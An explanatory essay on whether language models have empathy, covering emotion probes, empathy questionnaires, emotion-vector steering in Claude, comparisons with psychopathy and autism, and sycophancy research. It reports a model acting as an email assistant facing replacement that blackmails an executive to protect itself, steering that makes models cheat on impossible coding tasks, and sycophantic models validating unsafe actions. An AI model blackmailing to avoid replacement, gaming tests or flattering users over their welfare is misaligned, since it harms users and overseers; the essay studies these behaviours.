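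Suppose h had two numbers, 2 and −1, and both constants were zero. With weights of 1 and 0.5, sadness would score 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5. With weights of −0.5 and 1, anger would score −2, so the probe would output "sad".

In *From Encoding to Generation* (October 2026), Bollepally, Yamauchi and West trained probes on the activations of a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Each activation is a list of 3,072 numbers. The researchers used 4,000 short descriptions of events, 400 for each of ten emotions. In one, a person had just lost a job (sad), and in another, a person had found a dent in their car door (furious). They trained the probes on 80% of the descriptions and tested the best one on the other 800.

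The probe identified the right emotion in 63.6% of the 800 descriptions, compared with 10% by chance and 54.6% for a method that looked only at which words appeared. The probe's lead of about 72 descriptions over the word-based method suggests that the model represents something beyond vocabulary. But most of the probe's success could have come from the words alone, and it was no better than the word-based method at telling "afraid" from "terrified".

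A probe can show that information is present in a model without showing that the model uses it. While writing replies, the model gave emotional tokens 1.89 times as much attention as other tokens in the user's message. Attention controls how much each earlier token feeds into the next calculation, so this hints that the emotional information affected the replies. To test that, researchers would have to change the representation and see whether the reply changed, as with the work on users' age and gender.

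### An empathy questionnaire for machines

Williams and Rosman's *Heartificial Intelligence* (2025) is the most direct comparison of affective empathy in language models and people. They gave 11 models from 2024 and earlier a set of psychological tests and compared the scores with published human results. These are the scores of the three most capable models.

| | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | People |
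|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strange Stories (out of 4) | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.51 |
| Understanding emotions in written situations | 80% | 71% | 73% | 71% |
| Naming emotions from photographs of eyes | 83% | 47% | 40% | 67% |
| Toronto Empathy Questionnaire | 14.0 | 12.0 | 12.5 | 44.6 |

Williams and Rosman concluded that large models consistently outperformed people on cognitive empathy but had much lower affective empathy. The claim about cognitive empathy is too strong. The human score for the Strange Stories comes from eight-year-olds, and on the written situations only GPT-4o clearly outscored the psychology students. Two of the three models did worse than people on the photographs, though such tests may measure face reading more than perspective-taking.

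The claim that language models have low affective empathy rests entirely on the Toronto questionnaire, on which GPT-4o scored more than four standard deviations below female psychology students. People high in psychopathy have a pooled deficit in affective empathy of 0.40 standard deviations. GPT-4o's gap is more than ten times as large, which is a reason to doubt that the questionnaire measured affective empathy in the model.

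Each of its 16 items is scored from 0 to 4. Half of them describe a lack of feeling, such as being undisturbed by other people's misfortunes, and are scored in reverse. A model that answered "never" to everything, because it has no feelings, would get 0 on eight items and 4 on the other eight, for a total of 32. To score 0, it would have to claim that it never cares and is always indifferent. Five of the 11 models scored exactly 0, and even GPT-4o's 14 is far below 32. Perhaps some replies like "I'm an AI and don't have feelings" were recorded as zeros, or the models handled the reversed items badly. Li, Chen and colleagues list inconsistent answers to reversed items as a known problem with language models, along with a bias towards socially desirable answers.

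Better scoring would not show whether a model's answers reflect what it feels. A woman who reports that other people's sadness makes her sad may be mistaken, but she can remember feeling sad. A model's answer depends on what people write about themselves and on how its developer trained it to describe itself. If one company trained its model to deny having feelings and another left the question open, the two models would get different scores whatever either of them felt. Researchers also routinely instruct models to answer questionnaires as people with particular personalities. A model told to answer as a devoted nurse would presumably score high, but this would show only that it can reproduce the answers devoted nurses tend to give.

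A high score would therefore be no better evidence of feeling than a low one. Williams and Rosman acknowledge that self-report is a doubtful measure of affective empathy even in people. They still attribute the low scores to a lack of genuine emotional experience, which the questionnaire can't establish.

### A fitting response is not a shared feeling

Bollepally and colleagues avoid self-report, but they redefine affective empathy as producing a response that suits another person's emotional state. By this definition, a swindler who says the right thing to a grieving widow has affective empathy. The definition doesn't require the resonance or concern that researchers study in psychopathy and autism.

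Bollepally and colleagues studied how a user's emotion carried over into a language model's reply. For each emotion, they calculated the direction in which the model's activations differed from the average. They then measured how closely the activations for each message and its reply aligned with that direction, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. The average alignment fell from 0.239 for users' messages to 0.125 for the model's replies. It fell most for furious and angry users and rose slightly for grateful users.

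We might read this fall as a deficit if affective empathy meant resonance, but it could be a success under Bollepally and colleagues' definition, because an angry user seldom needs an angry reply. They suggest this explanation, but add that training may instead have made the model prefer positive or neutral language. Nobody rated whether the replies were appropriate, and the model's instructions were to act as a medical assistant, which would encourage a calm tone. The researchers describe their comparison with human empathy as functional and do not claim that the model feels anything.

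### Emotion representations that change behaviour

Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic went further by changing the emotion representations in the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, averaged the model's activations over the stories for each emotion, and subtracted the average across all emotions. They then removed patterns that also appeared in neutral text and called the resulting direction for each emotion an emotion vector.

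The vectors respond to the meaning of a situation, not just its wording. In one test, a user reports feeling great after taking a painkiller and asks for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 milligrams to a life-threatening 8,000, the "terrified" vector became more active, although the user's words were just as cheerful.

To test whether the vectors affect behaviour, the researchers added them to the model's activations as it worked, a method called steering:

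h′ = h + α × s × v

Here v is the emotion's direction, s is the typical size of the activations and α is the strength of the push. In one experiment, an earlier version of the model played an email assistant that was about to be replaced and discovered that the executive in charge was having an affair. Without steering, it used blackmail in 22% of trials. Pushing it towards "desperate" with α = 0.05 raised this to 72%, and pushing it equally hard towards "calm" lowered it to zero.

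Steering towards "desperate" also made the model cheat more often on impossible programming tasks, sometimes with no sign of emotion in its text, so the vectors affect more than the tone of its writing. Sofroniew and colleagues call this "functional emotion", meaning that the representations influence behaviour much as an emotion would in a person. They stress that this does not imply subjective experience.

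A novelist also has to represent a character's despair to write what the character does next, but need not feel it. The vectors seem to work similarly, since the same ones are used for the user, the assistant and people in stories. They also mostly track the emotion relevant to the next few words. The researchers looked for a lasting representation of a speaker's mood and found one that worked on dialogues like those in its training data, but it picked out little emotional content in ordinary text. They point out that a language model may not need to store a mood, because it can look back at earlier parts of the conversation.

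Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, accepts that the steering results show a causal role but considers it limited. In a person, an emotion coordinates changes in attention, memory, judgment and readiness to act, and nobody has shown this coordination in a model. Zare adds three conditions for emotions to belong to an agent with a character of its own: a body or something like one that the agent must keep in order, continuity over time, and a model of itself that ties its history to lasting values. Zare allows that this analysis may be incomplete. Failing to meet the conditions would count against a human-like emotional life, but it wouldn't prove that a model feels nothing.

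The vectors also allow a rough comparison with resonance, which brain-imaging studies look for in overlapping responses to one's own pain and other people's. In Claude, the representation of the present speaker's emotion is almost at right angles to the representation of the other speaker's emotion. So while writing a reply, the model represents a sad user differently from a sad assistant, which looks more like keeping track of two people's emotions than like sharing the user's.

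But there was some matching too. Just before the model replied to messages about loss, its "sad" and "loving" vectors were both more active. It may have been preparing a sympathetic sentence, which a model could do without sharing the user's sadness. In the comment *How Emotions Affect LLMs*, Luo Lab, a neuroscience laboratory at Stanford, doubts how much such models can teach us about emotion in biological brains. The same doubt applies to using research on brains to draw conclusions about models.

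### The comparison with psychopathy

Some philosophers compared machines to psychopaths long before language models could hold a conversation. According to an argument in robot ethics from around 2010, moral agency may depend on emotions, which robots lack. A robot could then only follow rules, which would make it "psychopathic" and dangerous. According to the same argument, it might be enough if robots could learn to appear emotional and moral, because people also rely on appearances when they judge each other. DeBaets (2014), in *Can a Robot Pursue the Good?*, required more, including a physical body and "empathy in action".

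Today's models have much of that appearance, but it isn't a safeguard in itself, since superficial charm is an item on the Psychopathy Checklist. Test results like those of Williams and Rosman also encourage a newer version of the comparison, in which a model reads people well but feels nothing for them.

Language models have a limited likeness to people with psychopathy, in that both can be good at working out what people think without any established tendency to share their feelings. But in psychopathy, researchers have measured a weak response to others' pain in people who plainly have emotions of their own. There is no valid measurement of feeling in language models, so describing them as having "low affective empathy" means only that we don't know whether they share feelings.

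Psychopathy also involves self-serving motives, such as wanting to live off others or be in charge. A chatbot has no obvious use for money or status, but the blackmail experiment shows that a model can act to protect itself, at least when it plays an assistant under threat.

The steering results for blackmail only partly fit psychopathy. Steering the model toward "desperation" made blackmail more common, whereas psychopathy is usually associated with too little emotion. But steering it away from "nervous" also increased blackmail, and the model then expressed few moral reservations, which resembles the primary, low-anxiety variant of psychopathy.

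Language models and people with psychopathy also develop differently. In Blair's model, children learn from other people's distress not to hurt them, and psychopathy begins when this process fails. A language model has no such process. Much of its later training depends on ratings of its replies. These ratings are closer to a parent's punishment than to a victim's tears, because they come from an evaluator, not from the person who was hurt. A model could therefore learn what evaluators dislike without learning what harms people.

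However, developers train models to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests, and nothing comparable shapes a callous child. The older argument also assumed that a lack of emotion makes an agent dangerous, but the link between low empathy and aggression in people is weak. How dangerous a model is depends more on its goals than on whether it feels anything. The evidence doesn't establish that models have the selfish motives or damaged emotional life that the word "psychopath" implies.

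### Why autism fits less well

Language models do best at cognitive empathy, the kind in which autistic people differ most from others. GPT-4 outscored people with autistic traits on a test designed to detect autistic people's difficulties. Autistic people also tend to report high personal distress, and researchers have found nothing comparable in language models.

Language models resemble autistic people in one superficial way. Models have done better on simple stories than on interactive tasks, and autistic participants read people's thoughts as well as others did during a board game but worse during an unplanned conversation. The difficulties seem to have different sources, because most models failed at a word game that had clear rules, as the board game did, and instructions that spelled out what each player knew. Likening autistic people to machines could also reinforce the dehumanising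 idea that they lack empathy.

### Concern or a wish to please

In people, concern can vary independently of resonance, so the lack of established resonance in a model doesn't rule out concern. Without a way to detect felt concern in a model, researchers can at least test for its behavioural side, which is whether a model's choices depend on what is good for the user. Usually the user also likes what is good for them, and this makes the test difficult. The possible motives can be written as an equation:

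value of a reply = a × user's welfare + b × user's approval

If welfare and approval always rose together, nobody could tell a from b. Batson faced a similar problem with concern and personal distress, and separated them by giving people a chance to leave. In language models, flattery can separate a from b. Suppose a man asks whether he was right to miss his sister's wedding because of the seating plan. He would like to hear yes, but he might be better off apologising.

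Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Don't Blame The Preferences*, a November 2026 paper, measures it in several ways. One set of tests checks whether a model abandons a correct answer for a wrong one under pressure. Another measures social sycophancy, in which a model protects the user's self-image by validating their feelings, avoiding direct guidance or accepting a questionable premise.

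Approval seems to strongly influence how language models respond on personal matters. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes research in which AI systems validated users' actions more often than people did, even when the actions were unsafe or unethical. According to *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026), experiments showed that social sycophancy makes people less willing to repair conflicts and more dependent on AI advice. The man with the angry sister might feel better after the conversation but never ring her.

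Training can encourage sycophancy. *Sweet Talkers* (2026) reports that human raters and the models that learn from their ratings often prefer flattering answers to truthful corrections. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) likewise notes that people value truthfulness in principle, but their choices can reward agreement. *Position* (2026), a paper on users' well-being, raises the concern that models learn to confuse emotional support with endorsement. It cites conversations in which the assistant kept affirming unusual beliefs that frightened the users who held them. *SyPS* (2026) found that sycophancy depends on social cues, which can include a user's distress or wish for validation.

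Making a model warmer does not necessarily make it more concerned for the user. *Sweet Talkers* cites a finding that models trained to be warm and empathic are more sycophantic. Sofroniew and colleagues found something similar when they steered Claude towards "loving". In one test, a user believed that their paintings predicted disasters and was afraid to paint. Without steering, Claude suggested coincidence and selective memory, proposed a way to test the predictions, and advised the user to talk to someone about the anxiety. When strongly steered towards "loving", it called the paintings a profound gift and encouraged the user to paint happier things. Steering it in the opposite direction made it blunter.

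The "loving" version sounds more caring but leaves the user with a frightening false belief. The steering seems to have increased b relative to a in the equation. Sofroniew and colleagues also found that steering away from "loving", "happy" or "calm" reduced sycophancy but made the model harsher. Less flattery therefore doesn't necessarily mean more concern, since a model that criticised everyone would be as insensitive to users' welfare as one that praised everyone.

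Some of the evidence for flattery may also be misleading. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) found that common measures of social sycophancy penalise replies for being receptive, even where receptiveness is desirable. The result held when participants thought the person asking for advice was in the wrong. For example, the reply "I can see why the seating plan hurt, but I think you owe her an apology" validates the person's feelings and still tells them something they don't want to hear. *From Preference Data to Personalization* deals with part of this problem by labelling each user's claim for its validity and stakes, so that agreement counts against a model only when the claim needed correcting.

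Flattering language can also go with useful advice. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which an ordinary model's wording was measurably sycophantic, but talking to it made people's decisions more accurate on average where there was a right answer. It also brought their choices closer together instead of pushing each person further towards their first inclination. Making the model more sycophantic weakened this convergence. The benefits may not extend to a family quarrel, where people have more of their identity at stake and there is no right answer to check against.

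On this evidence, both a and b are above zero. Models' replies often serve users' interests, but they give users' approval more weight than a concerned friend would. Training can change this balance. When a user wrote about cutting off family and friends in favour of the AI, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied that it was honoured by the user's trust before raising a concern. After further training, the model raised its concern first and called the isolation a warning sign.

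Even a model that always put welfare first in such tests might not be concerned about anyone. Zare argues that replies evaluators approve of are not enough, and that we would need evidence of dispositions that stay stable when incentives change. A model that tells the painter the truth because evaluators reward candour is still seeking approval, from the evaluators rather than the painter.
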